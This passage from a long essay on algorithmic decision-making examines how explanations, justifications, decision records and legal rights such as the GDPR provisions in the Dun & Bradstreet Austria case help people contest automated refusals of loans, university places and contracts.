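| Communicative | A loan officer goes through the file with the applicant and answers questions until the applicant understands the score. | The applicant argues that an illness caused the defaults, and the officer either answers the argument or changes the decision. |

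The explanations all describe something that happened, so they are false if it happened differently. A justification is less constrained. Tajouri and colleagues allow a norm-oriented justification to cite a norm that played no part in the system's design, as long as the system complies with it. They suggest that this can make the justification stronger, because the lender can pick a norm that more people share. In the expressive model, an explanation has to report the values that the designers built in, perhaps without noticing, while a justification appeals to values that the recipient holds. Whether these are the same values is an empirical question.

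A technical justification is often the easiest for a lender to give, since it already has the test results. Tajouri and colleagues expect many laypeople to find it hard to follow or unconvincing. The argument also has a gap, which Huang and Grote's distinction between epistemic and moral justification makes clear. Epistemic justification concerns whether a model's output is reliable, while moral justification concerns such things as fairness, legitimacy and people's well-being. If the lender's scores are accurate, about 80 of every 100 applicants who score 0.8 would default, which is a good epistemic justification for the score. Better statistics won't settle whether the lender may turn away the 20 who would repay, because that is a moral question.

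According to Tajouri and colleagues, a justification can succeed only if both sides at least share a model of what makes a decision rational. They think the communicative model has particular strengths when the two sides' interests diverge, as those of a lender and a refused applicant usually do.

### University admissions in France

Tajouri and colleagues apply the four models to Parcoursup, a system that affects most French school-leavers who want to go to university. On the previous national platform, applicants ranked up to 24 choices. In oversubscribed subjects such as medicine, law and psychology, the platform often had to draw lots between equally good candidates. France's highest administrative court pointed out in December 2017 that the lotteries had no legal basis, and the government replaced the platform with Parcoursup in 2018.

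Parcoursup relies on a matching algorithm that David Gale published in 1962 with Lloyd Shapley, whose formula also underlies SHAP. In a version where the courses make the offers, it works like this:

1. Each course ranks its applicants and offers its places to those at the top.
2. Anyone with several offers keeps the one they like best and gives up the others.
3. The courses offer the freed places to the next applicants on their lists.
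4. This continues until nobody gives up an offer.

The result is stable, meaning no applicant and course would both prefer each other to what they ended up with. On Parcoursup, applicants submit unranked choices and decide between offers as they arrive from May to July.

Rejected applicants can appeal to the regional education authorities, which received about 23,000 appeals in 2018, 25,000 in 2019 and 23,400 in 2023. Applicants can also write to the head of a course or the president of a university to ask for a place or for the reasons they were rejected. Tajouri and colleagues, citing the 2024 book *Contester Parcoursup* by Allouch and Espagnolo-Abadie, report that a single department may receive between 500 and 1,000 of these requests a year, and that some universities send automatic replies drafted by their legal and academic staff.

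The education ministry can accurately explain how the matching works, and the platform offers technical help. But that help concentrates on the algorithm's design, while applicants want to know, for example, whether a particular course is worth including among their choices. It also covers the matching, when applicants need an explanation of how they were ranked. Suppose a course has 200 places and ranks an applicant 300th. An explanation of the matching shows why 300th was not high enough that year, but not why the applicant came 300th rather than 150th, because the department produced that ranking using its own criteria. Some departments rank applicants by hand and others use local algorithms, and a parliamentary report in 2020 found that applicants considered the variety of criteria opaque.

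The norm-oriented model did no better. Parcoursup's designers maintain that it complies with the 2018 law that introduced it and with data protection law. Most rejected applicants don't dispute this. They appeal to a different norm, believing that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice, so the system can comply with the law and still disappoint them. One head of a psychology department admitted that, with so few places, very good candidates may be turned away.

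The applicants also did not share the values that the system expresses. The ministry sees it as an efficient way to match preferences with places, while some parents complained that everyone hides behind the algorithm. Tajouri and colleagues find that the communicative model was missing altogether, because applicants had almost no chance to discuss a refusal with anyone.

They conclude that dialogue is the most promising remedy. The case shows fairly well that the existing answers failed, but it includes no group of applicants who had a real discussion and then accepted their rejection. The people who appeal may also be unusual. Tajouri and colleagues say they often have very good school records and highly educated parents. In a 2019 survey, only 27% of students called the platform unfair.

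Dialogue on this scale would also take a lot of time. If each conversation lasted half an hour, 1,000 requests would take one department 500 hours. Involving people before any decisions are made might be more practical. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) describes an earlier project in which the people affected by a system for distributing donated food helped to design it. They could choose which values it should prioritise, such as short journeys or access to food. Afterwards they were more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation to someone else. A university could similarly let schools and students debate once a year how much weight to give grades and motivation, although this would not tell a particular applicant why they came 300th.

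### The argument for putting justification first

If true explanations can leave people dissatisfied, perhaps institutions should stop providing them. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people can trust a model nobody understands, as long as it is reliable and its use is justifiable. They start from a distinction in the philosophy of action between a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, and a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has a contagious disease and donates blood because the blood service will test it. This motivating reason explains his donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other patients at risk.

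Babic and colleagues think methods like LIME and SHAP are meant to give motivating reasons but can't, because they only build a simple approximation of the model after the fact. People can give normative reasons without looking inside the model. For example, when a patient asks why he is low on the waiting list for a kidney, doctors can discuss his need, his chance of surviving the operation and the claims of the other patients.

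Their main analogy is with appeal courts. An appeal judge asks whether the reasons in the written judgment are sound, and doesn't try to find out what really moved the trial judge, who may be a former prosecutor sympathetic to the police.

They also argue that understanding a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. And if a simple, transparent algorithm allocated organs fairly except that it penalised anyone who drives a red sports car, people who learned how it worked would trust it less. This example shows that transparency doesn't guarantee trust, but it is an odd one to use against explanation. People would learn about the penalty only when somebody explained how the algorithm works, because a general defence of the allocation policy would not mention it.

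A justification may also depend on an explanation. Babic and colleagues imagine a waiting list on which 50 white patients in poor health all come ahead of 50 younger, healthier Black patients. They find this order hard to defend, but suggest that someone could try if a coin toss had produced it. That defence works only if there was a coin toss, so it needs a true account of how the order came about. Judging the results alone requires no such account. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends such an approach, on the grounds that the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems.

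Babic and colleagues object to after-the-fact explanations of complex models, not to explanation in general. They still favour models simple enough to read wherever these perform well enough. They also doubt that machines should write justifications, because choosing between values is a job for people.

Other philosophers go further and hold that justifiability serves every purpose of transparency at least as well as transparency does. On this view, a second AI system could write an argument for each of the lender's decisions, and a loan officer would accept or reject the recommendation based on that argument. How the first model arrived at 0.8 would not matter, because it would not affect whether the refusal was right. An applicant who wanted to plan would do better to meet reasonable lending standards than to study the model's quirks.

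All of this depends on the officer checking the model's recommendations. If the officer approves whatever the model recommends, the quirks determine who gets a loan, and an applicant who meets every reasonable standard may still be refused. Defenders of this view reply that a wrong recommendation is likely to come with a visibly bad argument, but they accept that people can be fooled by plausible ones. The letter that phi-2 generated for Pratama and Tseng, described earlier, gave believable reasons for a high risk score but got most of them backwards. An officer without access to the actual contributions could easily have approved it.

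### Górski on credit scoring

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) makes this argument about loans in particular, using a distinction from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification is how they support it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of the evidence, not because of the daydream.

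Górski applies this distinction to judges, whose decisions may be influenced by intuition or bias but who have to justify them with legal sources. Nobody expects a judgment to include a record of the judge's neurons firing, yet Górski thinks explanation methods often give borrowers something similar. Likewise, a Polish court that relies on an expert witness can't justify its ruling just by reporting that the expert decided the matter, and a bank that buys a score from an agency shouldn't be able to justify its decision that way either.

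According to Górski, the borrower should get a convincing account of the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, connected by a chain of argument. A technical explanation alone is a "regulatory fiction" that complies with the law on paper but gives the borrower nothing to use. Górski cites earlier experiments, including some of his own, in which lawyers read texts with markings on the passages that had most influenced an AI system's classification. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the markings because they were used to working with facts and arguments.

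Górski would keep technical explanations, despite his paper's title. He interprets the right to an explanation in EU law as covering a legal justification as well as a technical account. He has a strong case that a table of weights is not enough for a borrower.

The case for legal justification as the remedy is weaker, because Górski's main test is whether borrowers can act on what they learn. An applicant can't do much after being told that the refusal complies with responsible-lending rules. The 1,200-euro answer is far more useful, and it is a technical explanation. A justification is most useful to someone who wants to argue that the lender broke its own rules or that the rules are bad.

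### Acceptable but insincere

If a justification only has to be acceptable, a dishonest one may work as well as an honest one. Tajouri and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using the example of a company whose software rejects every job applicant who lives outside a particular affluent neighbourhood. The company says it prefers to hire nearby people to support the local economy and strengthen community ties. Many people would find that reasonable, but the company may really be using addresses to keep out applicants from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas.

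Their French case contains a real example of a similar problem. By their account, regulations forbid universities to select Master's students by grades, but the director of one law programme told Allouch and Espagnolo-Abadie that selection was based on grades anyway. The official platform records that a rejected applicant's level was "satisfactory", while that of admitted applicants was "excellent". One student who wanted to become a notary, and had done internships in the profession, felt that the university had ignored her plans and experience. If her programme worked like the director's, she was right, and the reason on the platform hid this from her.

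Babic and colleagues admit that decision makers can produce false justifications, but argue that having to give a justification is still a check on power because it commits the decision maker to a statement that others can examine. On the appeal-court analogy, a sound reason remains sound whatever the motive behind it.

However, they make an exception in a footnote for a judge who took a bribe, even though the judge's written reasons might be excellent. This is presumably because the judge would have found equally good reasons for the other side if it had paid, so the reasons in the judgment did not control the result. An insincere justification has the same fault, and it affects more than one case. If the company doesn't really care about local ties, it will ignore them whenever they would favour somebody it doesn't want.

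This suggests comparing cases. Suppose a lender refuses applicants from one ethnic group above a risk score of 0.5 and from another above 0.6, and writes to each refused applicant that their risk exceeds its limit. Each letter looks fine on its own, but anyone who compares letters from both groups can see the bias without knowing anything about how the model works.

### Would a faithful explanation expose it?

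As another remedy, Kolářová and Schmude want justifications to accompany explanations. By a justification they mean a statement of the norms and values that guide a system's use, not text that merely rationalises a single output. In the scheme they adopt, the institution states its goals and then supplies a factual record to show that it kept to them. If the record doesn't match the goals, others can hold the institution responsible. For example, if an organisation claims that its algorithm is race-neutral and a decision looks racially biased, the person affected should be able to trigger a review.

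How much a faithful technical explanation contributes to such a record depends on what the decision maker is hiding:

| What is hidden | Example | What a faithful technical explanation shows | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor in the model | A lender cites income, but the applicant's district raised the score most | The district's contribution | Nothing more, for this purpose |
| Unequal thresholds | A lender refuses one group above 0.5 and another above 0.6 | How the model reached each score, but not the thresholds | Comparing decisions across groups |
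| A motive | A company defends its address filter as support for local ties | That the address decided the result, which the company already admits | Testing whether the filter fits the stated aim |
| A human's criterion | A Master's programme selects by grades and doesn't say so | Nothing, if staff selected by hand | Comparing the grades of admitted and rejected applicants |

So the requirement works well against lies about what the model used, but it doesn't rule out the address filter. The company's explanation and justification agree, since both mention the address.

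An investigator can still test whether the filter serves the company's stated aim of hiring people who live nearby, by submitting applications that are identical except for the address. If the software rejects an address in a poor district ten minutes away, the filter doesn't serve that aim. This wouldn't prove a discriminatory motive, since a careless manager might have drawn the same boundary. But the justification fails either way, so nobody has to prove the motive.

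Such tests work best when the institution has committed to a justification in advance. A company that can choose its justification after a complaint can look for one that happens to fit the filter. Brandes observes that nobody can contest a rule that was never recorded. If the company had to write down its aim before building the filter, it would have less room to invent one later.

Stating a system's aims does little to justify its decisions without a record of whether the system met those aims. Kolářová and Schmude illustrate their proposal with a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. The plan was halted in 2020. The researchers designed two information sheets for jobseekers. One gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm them, and the other lists the ethical principles that the agency said guided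 the system's development. They suggest that a further sheet could describe whether the system met those principles in practice. Without it, jobseekers would have only the agency's word, and the company with the address filter could produce an equally attractive list.

Most of these checks require knowing other people's scores, their grades or the reasons they were given. A rejected applicant has only their own letter and usually no right to see anyone else's. Kolářová and Schmude therefore put the main responsibility for checking on public institutions, and want individuals to have a simple way to report suspected problems.

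## What does a person need in order to contest a decision?

If the refused applicant thinks the lender has made a mistake, they have to persuade somebody with the power to reverse the refusal. Recourse won't help with that, because it accepts the refusal as correct. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, an applicant who seeks recourse has to become a safer borrower before the lender's decision should change, while one who contests the refusal believes that they would have repaid the loan all along, so only the decision has to change.

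Huang and Grote describe contesting a decision as adversarial, unlike recourse, where both sides cooperate because they treat the decision as sound. If a loan applicant finds an error, the lender may lose trust or face a claim, so it may prefer not to reveal errors.

Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. On their account, a person can contest a decision once they have information that meets the triggering standard. Freiesleben and colleagues ask for more, because they want to know what should make a decision maker change its decision.

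### When is a refusal wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues compare the decision a lender makes with two decisions it would ideally make. Their model estimates the probability that someone will repay, and the lender approves people above a threshold. The model in the loan example estimates the probability of default, so the inequalities below say when the lender refuses. (A threshold of 0.6 for repayment corresponds to 0.4 for default. At 0.5 the two are the same.)

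Let y be 1 if the applicant would default on this loan and 0 if they would repay it. Let x be the applicant's true features, x̃ the features in the lender's file, and τ the threshold, here 0.5.

- The normatively correct decision is to refuse if y = 1 and approve if y = 0.
- The epistemically correct decision is to refuse if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true probability of default among people with features x.
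- The actual decision is to refuse if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the lender's model.

"Normatively correct" here means only that the decision fits the lender's aim of lending to people who will repay. "Epistemically correct" means the decision fits what anyone could infer about the applicant from the features, given how much risk of error the lender accepts. Someone with a true risk of 0.3 should get the loan by the epistemic standard, even if they later lose their job and default.

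A decision can fall short of these standards in several ways, which Freiesleben and colleagues arrange in four levels. The strongest ground for reversal comes first:

| Level | What it means for the refused loan |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The applicant would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The true risk for someone with the applicant's real features is 0.5 or less |
| Somewhere contestability | The model leads to a wrong decision about some similar applicant, who may not be this one |
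| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's score for some similar applicant is wrong, perhaps without changing any decision |

"Similar" means within a chosen distance of the features in the file. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the file is correct, epistemic contestability implies somewhere contestability, which implies somewhere inaccuracy. The first implication fails without this condition. If a stranger's default is recorded in an applicant's file, a perfect model will make the wrong decision about the applicant, even though it is right about everyone who really has those features.

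Normative contestability doesn't imply any of the other kinds. If the true risk of default is 0.8, 20 of every 100 such applicants would repay. Refusing one of those 20 is normatively wrong but epistemically correct.

### What an odd explanation can prove

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find grounds for a challenge by comparing an explanation with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from 1,000 German credit records. Their model refused someone a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME's explanation also indicated that asking for more money improved this person's chances. Most people would take that as a sign of a fault, and the model was in fact poor. It classified 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%.

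A person who uses a counterfactual to contest a refusal relies on the intuition that two nearly identical applicants should get the same decision. If that intuition is sound and the model refuses one such applicant but approves the other, one of the decisions must be wrong. But it could be the approval, so the counterfactual alone doesn't show that the refusal was wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues show this with a small invented model. To apply it to loan default, suppose a person's true risk equals the share of their income that goes on debts, but the model returns twice the distance between that share and one half. For someone who spends 80% on debts, it returns 0.6, and the lender refuses. For someone who spends 74%, it returns 0.48, and the lender approves. Their true risks are 0.8 and 0.74, so the lender should refuse both. The counterfactual that the first applicant would have been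 approved at 74% therefore exposes a real error in the model, even though the lender was right to refuse that applicant.

The intuition used with LIME is that a feature should push the score in a particular direction. In the same invented model, somebody who spends 40% of their income on debts would get a better score by spending 45%. LIME would show this, and anyone could see that it makes no sense. Some scores in this neighbourhood are therefore wrong, but the decisions are all correct, because the lender approves everyone who spends between 30% and 50% and their true risks are all 0.5 or less. Even concluding that some scores are wrong requires LIME's formula to fit the model closely enough that its mean squared error is smaller than the variance of that feature's term.

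With anchors, the intuition is that certain facts are reason enough to approve someone. Suppose that, according to an anchor, the model refuses 95% of similar applicants who have two defaults and an income below 1,000 euros, and that the applicant believes ten years in the same job is enough to deserve a loan. If more than 5% of similar applicants meet both descriptions, the model must be refusing somebody it should approve by the applicant's standard, though again this may not be the applicant.

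The argument about anchors is weaker than the other two. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample, the intuitive rule doesn't cover the applicant. If a sound rule did cover the applicant, the refusal would be wrong. But that conclusion wouldn't depend on the anchor, so Freiesleben and colleagues are still right that the explanation method doesn't settle the case.

Most models make some mistakes, so a mistake about a similar applicant is a poor reason to reverse a decision. It might justify a second look, especially if the explanation suggests discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant called Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. The extra year might be the smaller change by the program's measure of distance, but they argue that Kenji may rely on the counterfactual about race. A counterfactual can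 trigger a review if it changes a feature that the decision maker was not entitled to use and the result depends on that feature robustly enough.

Kenji would first have to learn that this counterfactual is true. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test every combination of changes to the suspect features. Three features give at least seven combinations, and ten give at least 1,023.

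A person may also need other evidence to support a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, whose personality test kept him out of service jobs, would have needed to show that his bipolar disorder had lowered his score and that it didn't matter for the work. He had reports from earlier jobs that helped with the second point, but another applicant with the same score might not have any.

Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Freiesleben and colleagues want something similar, which they call what-if access. A loan applicant could then choose which counterfactuals to test, so the lender would have less control over what the applicant finds out.

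### Three kinds of evidence that should reverse a decision

The first kind of evidence Freiesleben and colleagues describe is disagreement among equally good models. Some of the choices developers make when building a model are arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals.

Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse this applicant while 30 would approve. If refusal is correct, 30 of the models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This assumes that the file is correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

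The 30% reflects how the lender arrived at its model. It isn't the probability that this refusal is wrong, because if refusal is correct, every model that refuses is right. Freiesleben and colleagues also don't say how much disagreement should reverse a decision. A 70–30 split seems a good reason to have a person review the case, but a weak reason to approve the loan automatically.

Incorrect data make a much stronger case. Suppose one of the applicant's two recorded defaults was a mistake, and correcting it lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.45:

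1. For the file as it stood, p̂(x̃) = 0.8. This is above 0.5, so the lender refused.
2. For the corrected file, p̂(x) = 0.45. This is below 0.5, so the same model and threshold lead to approval.
3. If the model's decisions are epistemically correct when its data are correct, then approval was the correct decision.
4. The lender refused, so the refusal is epistemically contestable.

The lender could reject step 3 only by questioning the model it uses for everyone else. The applicant doesn't have to prove that they would repay. If the score is accurate, 45 of every 100 people with that score default. The lender still lends to such people, so by its own standards it should lend to this applicant.

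To make this argument, the applicant needs to see the entries in the file, prove that one of them is wrong and find out what score the model returns without it. The SHAP breakdown doesn't give the corrected score, because it combines both defaults into one number. If the corrected score had been 0.6, the applicant could still insist on a correction, but the refusal would stand.

The third kind of evidence is a fact outside the file that would overturn the result. Let X stand for the features the model uses and E for the extra facts. E is overruling evidence if the lender should refuse given X alone but approve given X and E together:

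P(default | X) > τ, but P(default | X, E) ≤ τ

Perhaps 80 of every 100 people with this applicant's features default, but only 30 of every 100 whose earlier defaults came from an illness that is now over. Even if the file is accurate and the model is excellent, the lender has ignored something important. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed in 1947. Under this principle, people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

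They also offer a proof that ideal models with the extra features make no more normatively wrong decisions, on average, than ideal models without them. The proof seems to need a threshold of 0.5, where wrongly refusing someone counts as much as wrongly approving someone. A cautious lender that refuses anyone with a default risk above 0.2 might make more mistakes in total with better information, because it would turn away several good borrowers to avoid one default, though it would still make fewer of the mistakes it cares most about.

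In practice, the lender usually has no model that includes the illness, so the applicant has to argue that it changes the risk enough to change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the two to negotiate. Some refusals are wrong in ways that no evidence could show. Their example is an applicant who looks certain to default but will later win the lottery and repay.

All this would require lenders to train extra models, answer people's queries and read what applicants send in, and the queries might reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest means little without such evidence, and that a decision maker who can't provide it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

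### Challenging the decision maker's own rules

The scheme binds lenders only to their own aims and standards. Freiesleben and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because most disputes never reach a court and a lender can't easily dismiss an argument based on its own principles. But the scheme doesn't help an applicant who thinks 0.5 is too strict.

It might not have helped the man whom Svea Ekonomi refused in Finland, either. The tribunal found the refusal discriminatory, but it may still have been epistemically correct if people in his statistical group did default more often. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside because other researchers already study them, but they accept that people can contest a decision on both ethical and epistemic grounds.

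Freiesleben and colleagues describe Algocate, which Henin and Le Métayer presented in 2021, as an interactive tool that generates evidence for and against a decision and lets people contest the decision by appealing to norms and justifications. A norm against using someone's mother tongue could then count against refusing them a loan, even if mother tongue helped to predict default.

Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea is sound but hard to put into practice. Someone first has to write out all the norms in logical form and rank the strength of the possible arguments. Suppose a lender has one rule against lending to people with two recent defaults and another that makes allowance for illness. Someone must decide which rule is stronger before the tool can be applied to the case, and the applicant may want to contest that very decision.

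*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes a related approach with a similar difficulty. An organisation's lawyers and developers would translate the relevant laws and policies into precise rules for the software, with regulators and users taking part if possible. When someone contested a decision, the organisation would check whether the system had followed those rules in that case.

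Aler Tubella and colleagues use the example of the airline Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. The German competition authority investigated and cleared the company, partly because prices were comparable to those of earlier years. To let software check this, the researchers define prices as comparable if the price range for a class of seat differs by no more than 30% from the average for the same route and day over the previous five years.

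Such a rule is easy to check, but someone had to choose the 30%. If a lender's lawyers translate "lend responsibly" as "refuse above 0.5", an applicant can show that the lender broke the 0.5 rule but not that the rule is a bad reading of the law. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their approach to work best where regulation is clear and concerns the system's own behaviour.

### What policy experts think contesting involves

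Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI for *Two Means to an End Goal*. The experts came from European universities and public institutions, and some had belonged to the EU's expert group on AI. They sorted 40 cards, each naming a way to explain or contest a decision, into groups they chose themselves. They also discussed an algorithm that the French benefits agency CAF uses to look for welfare fraud, from the perspectives of the agency and of an invented claimant who had been flagged. Finally, they explored a map of the academic literature.

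The experts often put everything about explanation into a single group, but they divided contesting into several, with names such as "appeals procedure", "rectification", "judicial remedies" and "auditing". Some hadn't come across the word "contestability", and one preferred "redress".

Based on the interviews, the researchers distinguish technical explanation from justification, individual challenges from collective ones, and court challenges from those made through other channels, such as mediation or an ombudsman.

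The experts thought that a technical explanation alone doesn't give people enough to contest a decision. They also doubted that individual challenges do much to change a system. If an agency's policy is to single out poor claimants for investigation, the policy stays in place even when one claimant wins an appeal. The experts considered joint action more promising but thought that the EU had hardly explored it.

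In 2020, the British exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set final grades after the pandemic had stopped students from sitting exams. According to Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021), critics complained that students had no process for appealing their grades. After protests, teachers' assessments replaced the algorithm's grades. Collective pressure worked here, but most people who are refused a loan don't know anyone else whom the same model refused.

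Some experts worried instead about too many challenges. One feared that people would appeal just to delay decisions they knew to be acceptable, and another expected that any institution that handled appeals properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation". The study is useful mainly as evidence of what policy specialists think, because it included nobody whom CAF's algorithm had flagged.

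### What the record has to keep

A person can understand a decision perfectly and still have nothing to challenge it with. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five points at which a challenge can fail:

- Nobody tells the person why they got this decision.
- The person gets a reason but has no evidence with which to check it.
- The person has evidence, but nobody will hear the complaint.
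- Somebody hears it, but no standards determine who should win.
- The person wins, and nothing changes.

Stewart argues that research and regulation have focused on the first of these and neglected the second. In a set of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, challengers won or got a substantial settlement in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had at least partial access to evidence. Without access, they succeeded in only 1 of 11.

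The gap is large, but it doesn't show how much access to evidence helps. Stewart points out that cases that reach a court or regulator are unlikely to be typical. One person also classified all the cases, and counted borderline ones as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system. Challengers who can do that probably have stronger cases to begin with. Even full access isn't always enough. In six cases against online platforms, the challengers had it but lost because a US law, Section 230, protected the platforms from liability.

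An organisation can give an applicant only the evidence it has kept. Aler Tubella and colleagues say an organisation must store the inputs to a decision, the relevant state of the world at the time, and the version of the system then in use.

Brandes sets a higher standard, which he calls record sufficiency. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites must be able to do four things: explain the decision, see how far they may rely on it, work it out again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. What the record says about the decision must also be true. Brandes turns this into ten questions. For the refused loan, the answers might look like this:

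| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The scoring department asserted that the loan was too risky |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | Nobody could know whether the applicant would repay |
| What material did the decision rest on? | An income of 900 euros, a stable job, and two defaults with the source of each |
| Who or what decided? | The credit model, with its version number, and any loan officer involved |
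| Which rule applied, and how? | Refuse above 0.5; the score was 0.8 |
| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | A refusal of this application only |
| What does the result not establish? | That the applicant is dishonest or will certainly default |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Both defaults belong to the applicant |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, by running the stored model on the stored file, except for any judgement by the officer |
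| On what grounds can someone challenge it, and where? | Wrong or missing facts, to a named review team |

The third answer would let the applicant spot the stranger's default, and the ninth would let a reviewer learn that the score without that default is 0.45. A sufficient record can therefore document a wrong decision, and it is useful because it lets people find the error. Brandes would have the decision maker write the record when making the decision, since a reader can't tell a record written later from an excuse.

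Software can check that a record has an entry under every heading, but not whether the entries are true or specific enough to use. Brandes wrote a false record of an invented decision that listed a dissenting vote as agreement, and the record passed all his automatic checks. Detecting such a falsehood requires evidence from outside the record, such as a log that the decision maker doesn't control.

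Brandes also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, and one platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. None of the statements included a way to challenge the decision. However, these were entries in a public EU database, and the notices that users received may have contained more. Brandes hasn't tested whether people with sufficient records do better at contesting decisions.

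### Why somebody has to hear the challenge

An applicant with an excellent record of a decision still needs someone to send it to. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) studied 65 submissions to the Australian government about proposed AI ethics principles, one of which was contestability. The submissions came mostly from academics and companies, so they don't represent the people most likely to receive a bad decision. Together, they describe a challenge as a series of steps. The person has to learn about the decision and that they can contest it. They need an explanation to judge whether it's worth trying, and a clear way to ask for a review. Then somebody reviews the case and tells them the new result, which they may be able to contest too.

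None of the submissions described in detail how a person should ask for a review. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), a framework based on administrative law, sets out other points an organisation would have to settle, such as who may contest a decision and whether every decision is open to challenge. Some submissions proposed allowing lawyers or other groups to act for the affected person, and some proposed allowing class actions.

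The reviewer could be inside or outside the organisation. A lender's own staff can correct the file and reverse the refusal quickly, but they may not want to admit a mistake. An ombudsman or court is more independent, though going to court is slow and expensive. The Law Council of Australia suggested that people complain first to the company and then to an independent regulator.

Several submissions insisted on a human reviewer. Others mentioned that humans get tired, become complacent and have biases, and a bank warned that two reviewers might decide the same case differently. For the wrong default, a reviewer needs to do little more than check the evidence and run the model again. The illness is harder, because no model includes it and somebody has to judge how much it matters. A reviewer who is only allowed to rerun the model can't consider it.

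A hearing may also be worth having when it doesn't change the result. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) compares several theories of why people should be able to contest what AI produces when it assists a judge. In one theory the purpose is to correct errors, and in others it is also to respect people as rational individuals or as members of a community. If respect matters too, a lender owes a hearing even to an applicant it was right to refuse.

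Finally, the reviewer needs the power to correct mistakes. One of Stewart's examples of failure is a credit bureau that admits an error but doesn't update its records. The lender might approve this loan after seeing the score of 0.45, but if the stranger's default stays in the bureau's file on the applicant, the next lender may refuse them because of it.

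## What do laws require when they demand an explanation?

People who want to contest a decision may not get the evidence they need unless a law entitles them to it. In the leading EU case on that entitlement, an Austrian operator had refused someone a phone contract for 10 euros a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B).

### The case against Dun & Bradstreet

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the customer, CK, complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind her score. D&B went to court, arguing that because of its trade secrets it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

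In October 2019 a federal court ruled that D&B had broken the GDPR, because CK could not tell from this how D&B had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but D&B sent her nothing more. When she asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the council decided that D&B had already done enough.

CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B should hand over. The expert listed four things:

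- the personal data behind the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the rest of what it disclosed. She had good reason to check, because the information D&B had sent her indicated very good credit, while its actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure EU law required, and the Court answered on 27 February 2025.

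### Did the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

No article of the GDPR has that title. The right comes from several provisions, which apply to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data:

- Articles 13 and 14 require controllers that make automated decisions to tell people so without waiting for a request, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".
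- Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to the same information on request.
- Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A controller may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the ground is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.
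- Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached".

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that the GDPR does not give people a right to have a particular decision explained. The word "explanation" appears only in one recital, and recitals are not binding. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company obtains someone's data, usually before any decision is made, and Article 15 repeats their wording. Wachter and colleagues concluded that people could learn how a system works in general, but not why it reached a particular result.

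Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that the GDPR does contain a right to explanation, even though no single provision calls it that. They relied on the phrase "meaningful information", which they took to mean information that people can use to exercise their rights. Edwards and Veale (2017) doubted that an explanation would fully remedy the harms that algorithms cause, regardless of what the GDPR required.

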